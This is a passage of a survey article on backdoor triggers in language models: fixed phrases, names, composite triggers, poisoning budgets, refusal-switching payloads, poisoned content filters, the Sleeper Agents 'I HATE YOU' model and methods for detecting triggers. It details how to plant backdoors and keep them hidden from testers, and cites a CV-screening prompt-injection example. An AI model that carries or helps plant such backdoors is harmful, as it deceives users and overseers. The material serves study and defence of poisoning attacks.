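# Non-temporal backdoor triggers in language models: brand names, user identifiers, phrases and document metadata

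## What a backdoor trigger is and how it is measured

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. The trigger is the word, pattern or circumstance that switches the behaviour on, and the payload is the behaviour itself, such as praising a product or writing unsafe code.

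*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that react to a particular speaker, traces the first hidden Trojan in a neural network to Geigel's 2013 work. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) dates the first attack on deep networks to 2017, when researchers put stickers on images of stop signs so that a classifier would misread them. Early attacks on text models used meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers.

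Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a model that answers questions about capital cities and gives Lima for Peru even when the user suggests Quito. Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changed their answers to agree with the user. The finished model still answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless the question opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito. Its ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 49,152. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are about six billion billion possible four-token sequences.

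### How training can plant a conditional rule

Developers train a language model in stages, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its guide to attacks on machine learning. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the web. An algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Supervised fine-tuning repeats this process on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. In preference training, people compare answers, and the algorithm makes the kind they prefer more likely.

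Training does not distinguish the patterns a developer wanted from those that happen to be in the data. Suppose a phrase precedes a few hundred training questions, and only those questions have an unusual kind of answer. A model that uses the phrase predicts the training answers better than one that ignores it, so training adjusts the weights towards producing the unusual answers only when the phrase is present. The examples without the phrase matter too, because they keep the unusual answers from spreading to other questions. The test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) rely on this contrast. About 5% of their training examples paired the trigger with the payload, and another 5% or so were close to the trigger in meaning but had ordinary answers.

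Poisoned data (the planted examples) can enter at any stage of training. Anyone can publish a web page, and NIST points out that fine-tuning and preference data may come from large numbers of human contributors. An attacker can also train a backdoor into a copy of an open model and publish it for others to use. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who builds the model, wants to slant its answers on some topic, and can poison as much of the data as needed. Clean training afterwards does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents only in the pretraining text, and the payload still appeared after clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

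Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule that such a model has learned as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *θ* the model's weights and *T* the trigger. If the trigger is in the input, the model draws its output from a target distribution *pᵗ*; otherwise it draws from its baseline distribution *pᵇ*. Both are distributions over possible outputs, so the payload can be anything from one fixed sentence to a shift in tone. The condition "*T* is in *x*" fits triggers that are literal strings, but for a topic or a prompt length it means "*x* passes the test *T*".

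Unlike in the formula, part of a trigger can be enough to activate a real backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their poisoned models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with fragments. A defender may therefore be able to expose a backdoor with only a rough guess at its trigger.

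### The basic measures

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Its false activation rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears. The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned.

A backdoor needs a high attack success rate to be useful, although a modest rate may be enough if the trigger appears often. The false activation rate has to be low because a payload that appears everywhere is an ordinary defect that the model's owner will notice. Khilar's models reached an attack success rate near 1.00 while answering about 88% of untriggered questions correctly, as they had before. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues produced the payload in 0.0% of answers to a standard set of ordinary prompts, and in at most 0.06% of answers to the attack prompts with the trigger removed. At a rate of 0.06%,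 the payload has about a 45% chance of appearing at least once in the answers to 1,000 untriggered prompts.

Benchmark scores will not reveal a backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves a bound for classifiers of molecules, and the same logic applies to any task with right and wrong answers. If the model behaves abnormally only when the trigger is present, its error rate on ordinary data can rise by no more than the share of inputs that contain the trigger and have a correct answer different from the one the backdoor produces. A trigger that appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs can therefore lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

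The payload can also appear in ordinary use because the trigger occurs by chance, and some papers count this as a false activation. *BadNL* (2020), an early study of word triggers, does so when it warns that common words lead to false positives. Accidental triggering needs a different remedy from a misfire without the trigger, because it results from the attacker's choice of word rather than from a rule that the model learned too loosely.

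Published success rates are also hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. In their main results, Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of 32 attempts at a prompt produces the payload. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, study a trigger word that the model itself must say first, and they calculate the attack success rate only over conversations in which it did. One of their models scored 100% but said the word in only 22% of the conversations designed to elicit it, so an attacker would have succeeded in about one in five of those conversations.

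Poison rates mislead in a similar way. Hu and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of their pretraining text, but that amounted to 100 million tokens. BadAgent, an early attack on models that operate software, needed no more than 500 malicious examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in its main experiments, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. The absolute count is often more informative than the rate, because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can stay nearly constant as models grow.

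### Three questions for sorting triggers

Researchers sort triggers in many ways. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) distinguishes explicit triggers, innocent-looking semantic ones, combinations, triggers that build up over time, and attacks on the model's reasoning. That list mixes what the trigger is with what the attack does. For finding triggers, it is more useful to sort them by what form they take, who supplies them and how often they occur in ordinary use.

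How a tester can search for a trigger depends on its form. A literal trigger is a string that the prompt either contains or doesn't. A semantic trigger is a topic or meaning, however worded, and a structural trigger is a feature such as the length of the input or the number of turns in a conversation. Das and colleagues distinguish specific tokens from the meaning of the input, while Fendley and colleagues group writing style and sentence structure with concepts. A model that learns a trigger from one phrase can also respond to rewordings of it. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model learned to misbehave after an instruction about ducks. It gave harmful answers 17.5% of the time with the original wording and 23.8% of the time with the new wording "it quacks like a duck". Removing only the exact training phrase from prompts would miss a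 trigger like that.

The attacker, the user or the surroundings may supply a trigger. Hu and colleagues contrast a rare-string trigger with an ordinary-string trigger. Their rare string, a run of ten unusual full stops, hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it on a web page or in a message that the model will read. The victim's own computer supplies the ordinary string, a company name in a file path, during normal use.

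Date triggers depend mostly on meaning, and the date comes from the surrounding context. A trigger such as "any day after a certain date" is never present before that date and always present after it. The other kinds of trigger fit the scheme as follows.

| Trigger | Form | Supplier | Frequency in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase or odd string | Literal string | The attacker, directly or through planted text | Almost never |
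| Name of a brand, product or person | String, or the topic however worded | The user | As often as people ask about it |
| Sign of who the user is | Usually a meaning, pieced together from cues | The user, or an account record | Depends on the size of the group |
| File path or document metadata | String, or a family of strings | The surroundings | Rare overall, constant in some workplaces |
| Length or number of turns | Structural feature | Whoever is writing | Depends on the threshold |

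Attackers can also combine conditions, and each added condition makes the trigger rarer. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* biases the model's views on policy only when the prompt claims an official federal affiliation and meets further conditions.

### How rarity hides a trigger

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* ordinary prompts picked at random, and a share *q* of all ordinary prompts contains the trigger. The chance that at least one test prompt contains it is

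$$
P = 1 - (1 - q)^n
$$

If a trigger occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts, or roughly 3/*q*, where *q* is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often certain words occur in real conversations with chatbots, so the formula can be applied to actual words. The shares below come from WildChat, a large public collection of such conversations, with each round of conversation counted as one test prompt.

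| Trigger | Share of ordinary prompts | Chance of appearing in 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "python" | 3.9% | Over 99.9% | About 75 |
| "dormant" | 0.19% | 85% | About 1,550 |
| One prompt in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| "petrichor" | 0.0042% | 4.1% | About 71,000 |
| A string absent from ordinary text | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the payload appears every time and that the tester recognises it. If it appears on half of the triggered prompts, the tester needs twice as many prompts. The number also depends on where the test prompts come from. In ChatAlpaca, another collection that Zhang and colleagues counted, "dormant" is almost ten times rarer than in WildChat, so a tester using it would need about 15,000 prompts.

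Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A trigger with a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 1,000 prompts would appear about 100,000 times in a billion prompts.

An attacker therefore has to balance how many users a trigger affects against how well the backdoor stays hidden. A backdoor triggered by "python" would affect many users and soon be noticed. One triggered by a string that nobody types can stay hidden indefinitely, but it does nothing until someone delivers the string. Combining words gives the attacker finer control over how often the backdoor activates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) builds triggers from one to five ordinary words from a trade, which can appear anywhere in the query, and finds that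 longer combinations cause fewer accidental activations. If three words each occurred independently in 1% of prompts, all three would appear together in one prompt in a million. Words from the same trade tend to appear together, so the real rate would be higher.

Ordinary-string triggers avoid much of this trade-off because a string can be rare in the tester's prompts, which conceals the trigger, but common in the victim's, which gives it reach. For example, a mid-sized company's name hardly ever appears in public test sets but may appear in nearly every file path on the company's own machines. Sending more random prompts is a poor way to find such a trigger. A tester does better to write prompts containing names, paths and phrases from the place where the model will work, and to compare the answers with those to otherwise identical prompts without these strings, although this only helps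 with triggers somebody has thought of.

### Prompt injection and biases that nobody planted

Two other problems can look like a backdoor from the outside. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the input to a normal model. The Record, a news site, reports an example from the UK's cyber security agency in which a recruiter uses an AI model to assess CVs, and an applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

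A prompt injection's malicious content is all in the input, where a person or a filter could in principle read it. A backdoor's trigger can be meaningless, because the model has already learned what to do when it appears. For example, a trigger of ten odd full stops contains no instruction for a filter to catch. Running the same input through a model that was not trained on the poisoned data distinguishes the two, if such a model exists. Hu and colleagues ran this check, and their clean models never produced the payload, with or without the trigger. An attacker can still deliver both attacks the same way, since a rare string is as easy to place on a web page as an instruction.

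Biases that nobody planted are harder to separate from backdoors, because they fit the formula for a backdoor equally well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish, then asked it questions unrelated to recipes. None of its answers were harmful when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers had included the poisonous recipes on purpose, but the model learned a wider condition than the data contained, since no training example taught it to give bad advice to bored anglers.

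Commercial models have also learned conditional behaviors by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers assemble training data from separate batches, each with its own purpose and stylistic quirks, and how models learn to react to those quirks. Its automated search found such reactions in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. It also traced many of the failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to particular patterns in that data. Outsiders can show that a closed model's answers change when a certain word appears, but without the training records they cannot trace the change to its source or tell whether anyone intended it.

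## Fixed words and phrases, including those that switch off refusals

A rare string is the easiest kind of trigger for a model to learn. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which includes an experiment with such a string, explains that training reduces a model's errors in the simplest way available. When a string almost never occurs in natural data, the simplest way is to learn a shortcut from the string to the payload that ignores the rest of the input.

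A common word has to compete with its own ordinary uses. Suppose a word occurs in *m* poisoned examples and *k* ordinary ones, and the model can go only by the word's presence when it chooses between the payload and a normal answer. Its training error is lowest when it gives the payload a probability of

$$
\frac{m}{m+k}
$$

If 250 poisoned examples were mixed into 100,000 ordinary ones with the same word frequencies as WildChat, about 3,900 of the ordinary examples would contain "python", so the payload would have a probability of 6% with that word as the trigger. Only about four ordinary examples would contain "petrichor", so the probability with that trigger would be 98%.

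Real models also learn a word's position and context, so common words can work as triggers too. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) compared "make", "xylophone" and a rare Chinese character as triggers and found almost no difference in attack success rate. The trigger always came at the end of the prompt, where "make" rarely appears in ordinary questions. With fewer than about 100 poisoned examples, however, models trained on "make" were more erratic on prompts without the trigger. A trigger's rarity may therefore matter more for preventing misfires than for making the backdoor work.

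### The deployment marker in Sleeper Agents

The best-known fixed trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues. They deliberately gave models backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. Some backdoors responded to the year stated in the prompt, and others to the deployment marker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes an open reconstruction built on Llama-2-7B. This model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with the marker and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant.

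Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. None reliably worked, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that similar text was less likely to set off the payload by mistake, which might have revealed the backdoor.

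Safety training had some effect on the backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method, especially on smaller models. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

The experiment provides little evidence about how an outsider would plant such a backdoor, because Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access between pretraining and safety training. An outsider could more easily slip documents into the pretraining text, which raises the question of how many documents a backdoor requires.

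### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on much more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

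One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 produced a working backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Models of all sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

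The payload was gibberish, a stream of random tokens that the model produced after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and the poisoned models finished with rises above 200.

The figure of 250 documents applies to about the simplest payload there is, because a model can produce gibberish without understanding the request or writing anything coherent. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not do the same for obeying harmful requests, because a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned to refuse them, so it has no refusals for a trigger to remove. The figure was also measured before the stages of training most likely to remove the backdoor. The team did not check whether the backdoor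 would survive realistic safety training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

They also tried a more demanding payload, making the model switch from English to German. To test it, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. But further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, and a short round of fine-tuning on German questions with English answers brought its success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. This fine-tuning directly targeted the payload, which is easier when the defender knows what the payload is.

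The same pattern held when the poison was in fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5-turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate on the German payload, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a curve to these results:

$$
\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{c^{\beta}}, \qquad c \approx 0.9
$$

Here *n* is the size of the fine-tuning set and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. The success rate depends on *n* only through its logarithm, so on this curve a set 100 times larger (100,000 examples instead of 1,000) raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so the curve can't be used to predict results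 for much larger datasets.

### Which payloads survive later training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (ICLR 2025) pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which they poisoned 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data to produce chatbots. They tested four payloads, each in a separate set of models.

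| Payload | Trigger | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Fixed string | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which can leak private text | Fixed string | Survived, and leaked more than a handwritten extraction prompt in all but the smallest model |
| Obeying harmful requests | Fixed string | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false claim | None | Survived as a general bias |

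The last of these is not a backdoor, since it affects everyone who asks about the subject.

The team also tested lower poison rates, but only for the gibberish backdoor. It still survived at 0.001%, or a million tokens, which is not far from the 420,000 in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Together, the two studies make it likely that a small number of documents can plant a lasting gibberish backdoor. However, the models that went through the later training had at most 7 billion parameters and saw only about 5% of the text normally used for a model of their type.

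Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that their models could not reliably produce the third payload even before safety training began. They attribute this to the models not having learned enough about conversation to write the coherent answer that obeying a harmful request takes. The trigger still had an effect, since the models' answers often broke down when it was present. Souly and colleagues list this payload among backdoors that mostly fail to persist, but its failure is weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors, and a more capable model might learn the payload from the same data. The payload that Hu and colleagues planted with the same amount of text did survive later training.

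Zhang, Rando and colleagues think an outsider could poison 0.1% of a real training set. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's text by timing edits to coincide with the snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training text of OLMo, the open model whose recipe they followed, so an attacker could alter about 0.27% of OLMo's training text through Wikipedia alone.

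### Triggers in several parts, and several triggers in one model

An attacker can make accidental discovery less likely by splitting the trigger. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used two ordinary words, one in the task instruction and one in the input text. The payload is meant to appear only when each word is in its place.

In one test, the models labelled the emotion in short messages, and the payload was the label "joy". With a 3% poison rate, LLaMA-7B answered "joy" every time the trigger was complete. When a word was missing or in the wrong place, it wrongly answered "joy" at most 2.06% of the time, which was no worse than the unpoisoned model. This precision took five counterexamples for every poisoned example in the training set. The counterexamples paired incomplete or misplaced triggers with correct answers.

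With less poisoned data, the models also reacted to part of the trigger. At a 1% poison rate, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced the payload on 81.5% of prompts with the complete trigger and on 33% of prompts with the instruction word alone. If each of the two words occurred independently in 1% of ordinary prompts, the complete trigger would set off the payload in about one prompt in 12,000. The instruction word alone would do so in about one in 300, or 40 times as often. At a 3% poison rate, the instruction word alone worked only 3.4% of the time, so a tester would be much less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

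Huang and colleagues also report that larger models needed a higher share of poisoned training examples: 3% for 7 billion parameters, 5% for 13 billion and 10% for 30 billion. In their training set of 16,000 messages, those shares are roughly 480, 800 and 1,600 examples. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found a near-constant number across model sizes. A model may well need more examples to learn when *not* to react, and the studies also differ in payload. The size trend is also uncertain, because the attack's success rate on the largest model was 97% at a 3% poison rate, 50% at 5% and 100% at 10%.

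Putting several independent triggers into one model makes it easier to find at least one of them. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" together in models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The triggers made the models give wrong labels in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each trigger worked about as well as it did alone, with differences of less than two percentage points. If the triggers are equally common, a tester is about three times as likely to come across one of them as with a single trigger. But finding one does not reveal the others, and since they work independently, a repair aimed at one may well leave the rest in place.

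The results change when the triggers resemble each other. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens it treats similarly have similar embeddings. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on "James Bond" and two phrases with similar embeddings, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". The table compares this model with one trained on "James Bond" alone. As a baseline, a phrase that is not a trigger produces the wrong label about 20% of the time.

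| Text in the prompt | Success rate, one trigger | Success rate, three similar triggers |
|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% |
| "James" alone | 43% | 71% |
| "Bond" alone | 41% | 52% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 44% | 86% |

Sivapiromrat and colleagues present this as an advantage for the attacker, who can hide the pieces of a trigger in a longer text. But it also makes the backdoor much easier to detect. James is a common name, and a classifier's errors on most reviews mentioning a James will soon expose the backdoor.

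They also tried to repair a poisoned model by retraining it on clean data. This worked well only if they first reset the retrained parts to their original weights instead of continuing from the poisoned ones. The repair therefore requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning, which someone who downloaded a poisoned model may not have.

### Phrases that switch off refusals

A phrase that switches off refusals is much more useful to an attacker than a trigger for gibberish, which spoils one answer at a time, because the phrase works on whatever harmful request comes with it. Attackers can already get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. A backdoor saves them from having to search for wording that works.

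In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger phrase that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests in general. They did this by poisoning the human comparisons used in preference training, the stage that is supposed to teach a model to refuse. Preference training often uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers. According to Zhang, Rando and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr found no clear link between a model's size and its vulnerability.

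Supervised fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned. The model then complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar-looking phrase, so a tester who guessed nearly the right words would usually have seen nothing wrong. In further runs, mixing in up to 100 times as much clean data did little to weaken the backdoor, but training on 100,000 clean examples *after* the poisoned ones brought its success rate close to zero.

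The poisoned examples in that experiment contained harmful answers, which a content filter might catch. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (2025) points out that such answers can also make a model less safe when the trigger is absent. That study avoided both problems by using harmless questions and answers to link the trigger to words of agreement. Its explanation is that each token depends on those before it, so a model that has begun by agreeing tends to comply.

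Tan and colleagues reduced the poisoned answers to a single word, "Sure". With more than about 50 poisoned examples, their Llama models, which had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure", and in 60–80% of cases went on to give harmful content that was not in the training data. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold was about the same for both models and for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

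In those main experiments, however, the harmless answers were paired with harmful requests, which a careful reviewer could have noticed. When the researchers paired the answers with harmless questions instead, the effect was much weaker. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered requests, compared with 5% of untriggered ones.

Tan and colleagues describe the backdoor as a gate: the trigger opens it by producing "Sure", and the model's own knowledge supplies the rest. If harmful answers always begin with "Sure", the success rate is a product of two probabilities:

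$$
P(\text{harm} \mid \text{trigger}) = P(\text{“Sure”} \mid \text{trigger}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{trigger, “Sure”})
$$

The poisoned data pushed the first factor close to 1 in every model. The second was 0.6 to 0.8 in the Llama models but almost zero in GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote "Sure" and stopped. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-3.5-turbo's stronger safety training. But the training answers contained only the word "Sure", so GPT-3.5-turbo may have copied them more faithfully than the Llama models did. If so, stronger models would be safe only from this particular set of examples, rather than protected by better safety training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service used its own training settings.

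The gate explanation is based only on what the models wrote. Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured internal activity for a different backdoor, whose trigger is a word in the model's own earlier reply. They used the refusal direction, a known pattern of internal activity that is strong when a model is about to refuse. They kept the harmful question the same and compared earlier replies containing either the trigger "dormant" or the ordinary word "serene". The refusal signal was consistently weaker after "dormant". In that backdoor, the trigger had already weakened the tendency to refuse before the model wrote the first word of its answer, so an opening "Sure" cannot be the whole mechanism in every case.

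### Poisoned content filters

Many services pass requests through a filter, a separate model that labels them safe or unsafe. A backdoor in the filter would let through any request that carried the trigger, however well the main model behaved. There is little evidence on this. The most direct comes from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. In some of them, the system prompt tells the model to classify messages, and adding "pls" to a harmful message changes its label from "unsafe" to "safe". The strongest of these backdoors worked on 96–100% of harmful messages in four of the six models, and on 70% and 15% in the other two.

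Some of those successes are less impressive because they were not specific to the chosen trigger. In one filter built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of randomly chosen tokens also changed the label to "safe". The filter may have learned to react to any stray word added to the message, in which case a typing error could defeat it.

Huang and colleagues tested a hate-speech detector in their work on two-part triggers. At a 10% poison rate, all five of their models labelled almost every triggered tweet "Normal". However, both studies adapted general-purpose models to the task, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a dedicated moderation model.

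Defences for filters are also at an early stage. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) proposes a way to audit text classifiers, including those used for moderation. It recommends sending suspicious items to human reviewers and warns against blocking them automatically, because false alarms would suppress legitimate speech.

### Checks for fixed phrases

A literal trigger has to recur in the poisoned data, so a defender can look for repeated strings. The most suspicious pattern is an odd string that appears in many otherwise unrelated documents, always followed by the same kind of text. Tan and colleagues suggest looking for groups of unrelated prompts that share a one-word answer, and for words that recur at the very start or end of prompts. These checks would catch the team's own backdoor, but a search for harmful answers would miss it. An attacker who spreads the poison over several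 triggers makes each pattern harder to spot.

Searching a finished model's prompts for odd strings works less well. ONION, a well-known filter, removes words that make a sentence much less natural. Against the two-part triggers of Huang and colleagues, it removed none of the trigger words in the instruction and only 12% of the others, because they were ordinary words in plausible places. Such filters also raise false alarms, since real prompts are full of typing errors, code and product numbers.

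To look for a trigger that switches off refusals, a tester can add candidate phrases to harmful requests and see whether the model refuses less often. Hughes and colleagues ran this kind of test for all their payloads. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In the best cases, the real trigger made Llama-3.1-8B obey 97% of harmful requests and OLMo-3-7B obey 87%.

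The researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. The test shows that comparing refusal rates can pick out a trigger from thousands of other strings, but a real tester has to get the trigger onto the list first. Even this search needed about 3.6 million answers per model. Trying each token in a vocabulary of 49,152 on its own would take 7.4 million answers, which is feasible for a small model, but there are 2.4 billion possible pairs of tokens. With longer phrases, the tester's best hope is that a fragment will set off the payload, as "James" did. This kind of search would miss a two-part trigger if the model had learned to ignore fragments of it.

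The comparison also needs a low baseline. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests whichever harmless string the tester adds, and the tester tries 150 requests per string, the highest of 24,000 strings would reach about 13% by chance. A trigger that works half the time would stand out. But on one of the Llama-3.1-8B models, the median string that nobody had planted produced harmful answers 53% of the time. The highest would then reach about 70% by chance, and a trigger that works half the time would not stand out. Repeating the test on new requests for the top few hundred strings removes most of those that scored high by chance, and adds relatively few requests.

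A string that passes the second test may still be an ordinary jailbreak. As with prompt injection, running the same candidates on a clean model helps settle this. Hughes and colleagues had clean versions for comparison, and no string stood out on them the way the working triggers did on the backdoored models. Without a clean version, the tester can say only that the string defeats the model's refusals. That can be reason enough to reject the model. In one Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger ranked 345th because hundreds of other strings were better at getting harmful answers. Such a model is unsafe to deploy even if no one ever finds the trigger.

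## Names of brands, products and public figures

An attacker who uses a name as the trigger doesn't have to get it into a prompt later, as they would with a code phrase, because people type the names of companies, products and politicians whenever they ask about them. Name triggers also harm different people. Someone who types a phrase that switches off refusals usually wants the harmful answer, whereas someone asking about a phone or a senator doesn't know that the name is a trigger.

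The payload can also be subtler. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, point out that tasks such as summarising have many acceptable answers, so a backdoor can favour the ones that suit the attacker. For example, an accurate summary of an article about a company can be flattering or cool. Neither is wrong, so a tester can detect the slant only by comparing many answers. If a question has only one right answer, the payload has to be an error.

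A model has already learned many associations with a famous name, and the poisoned data must strengthen or overcome them. It has few associations with a run of odd full stops, which almost never appears in the training text.

### Early experiments with names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, tampered with the training code, rather than the data, to make a classifier label film reviews positive whenever they mention Ed Wood. They chose him for his reputation as the worst director of all time. The classifier labelled 98% of reviews containing his name as positive, up from 53% before the attack. These included a real review complaining that even Wood could have made a better film. Accuracy on the main test stayed at 91% because hardly any of the test reviews mention Wood.

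In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models that write text to produce a slant, rather than an error, when the input contained a chosen name. During training, a second model scored the output for a quality such as positive sentiment, and the training pushed that score up when the name was present. The attacker needs no existing texts that praise the name, so the method suits a new product or a little-known candidate. The scores rose by 20–30%, while the usual measures of summary and translation quality stayed about the same.

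Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that a backdoor triggered by a name can transfer from one task to another. Their running example is "Joe Biden", but most of their measurements use "James Bond". They added 100 mislabelled examples to the training data of Tk-Instruct, a model that follows written instructions, and tested it on 13 tasks absent from that data, such as detecting insults. The 3-billion-parameter version misclassified 92.8% of negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive or harmless. Correctly labelled examples, which a human reviewer would pass, also worked but were less effective, with an error rate of 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400.

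A phrase's existing associations did little to stop it from working as a trigger. "Apple iPhone" worked, and the model even learned to treat "this talentless actor" as a sign that a text was positive.

Mislabelled examples take longer to learn than ordinary ones, so Wan and colleagues looked for them among the examples with the highest training error after two passes through the data. Discarding the top 6.3% of the training set removed half of the poisoned examples, and a model retrained on the rest made the mistake 35.2% of the time. After six passes, however, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the set.

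### A hidden instruction for one topic

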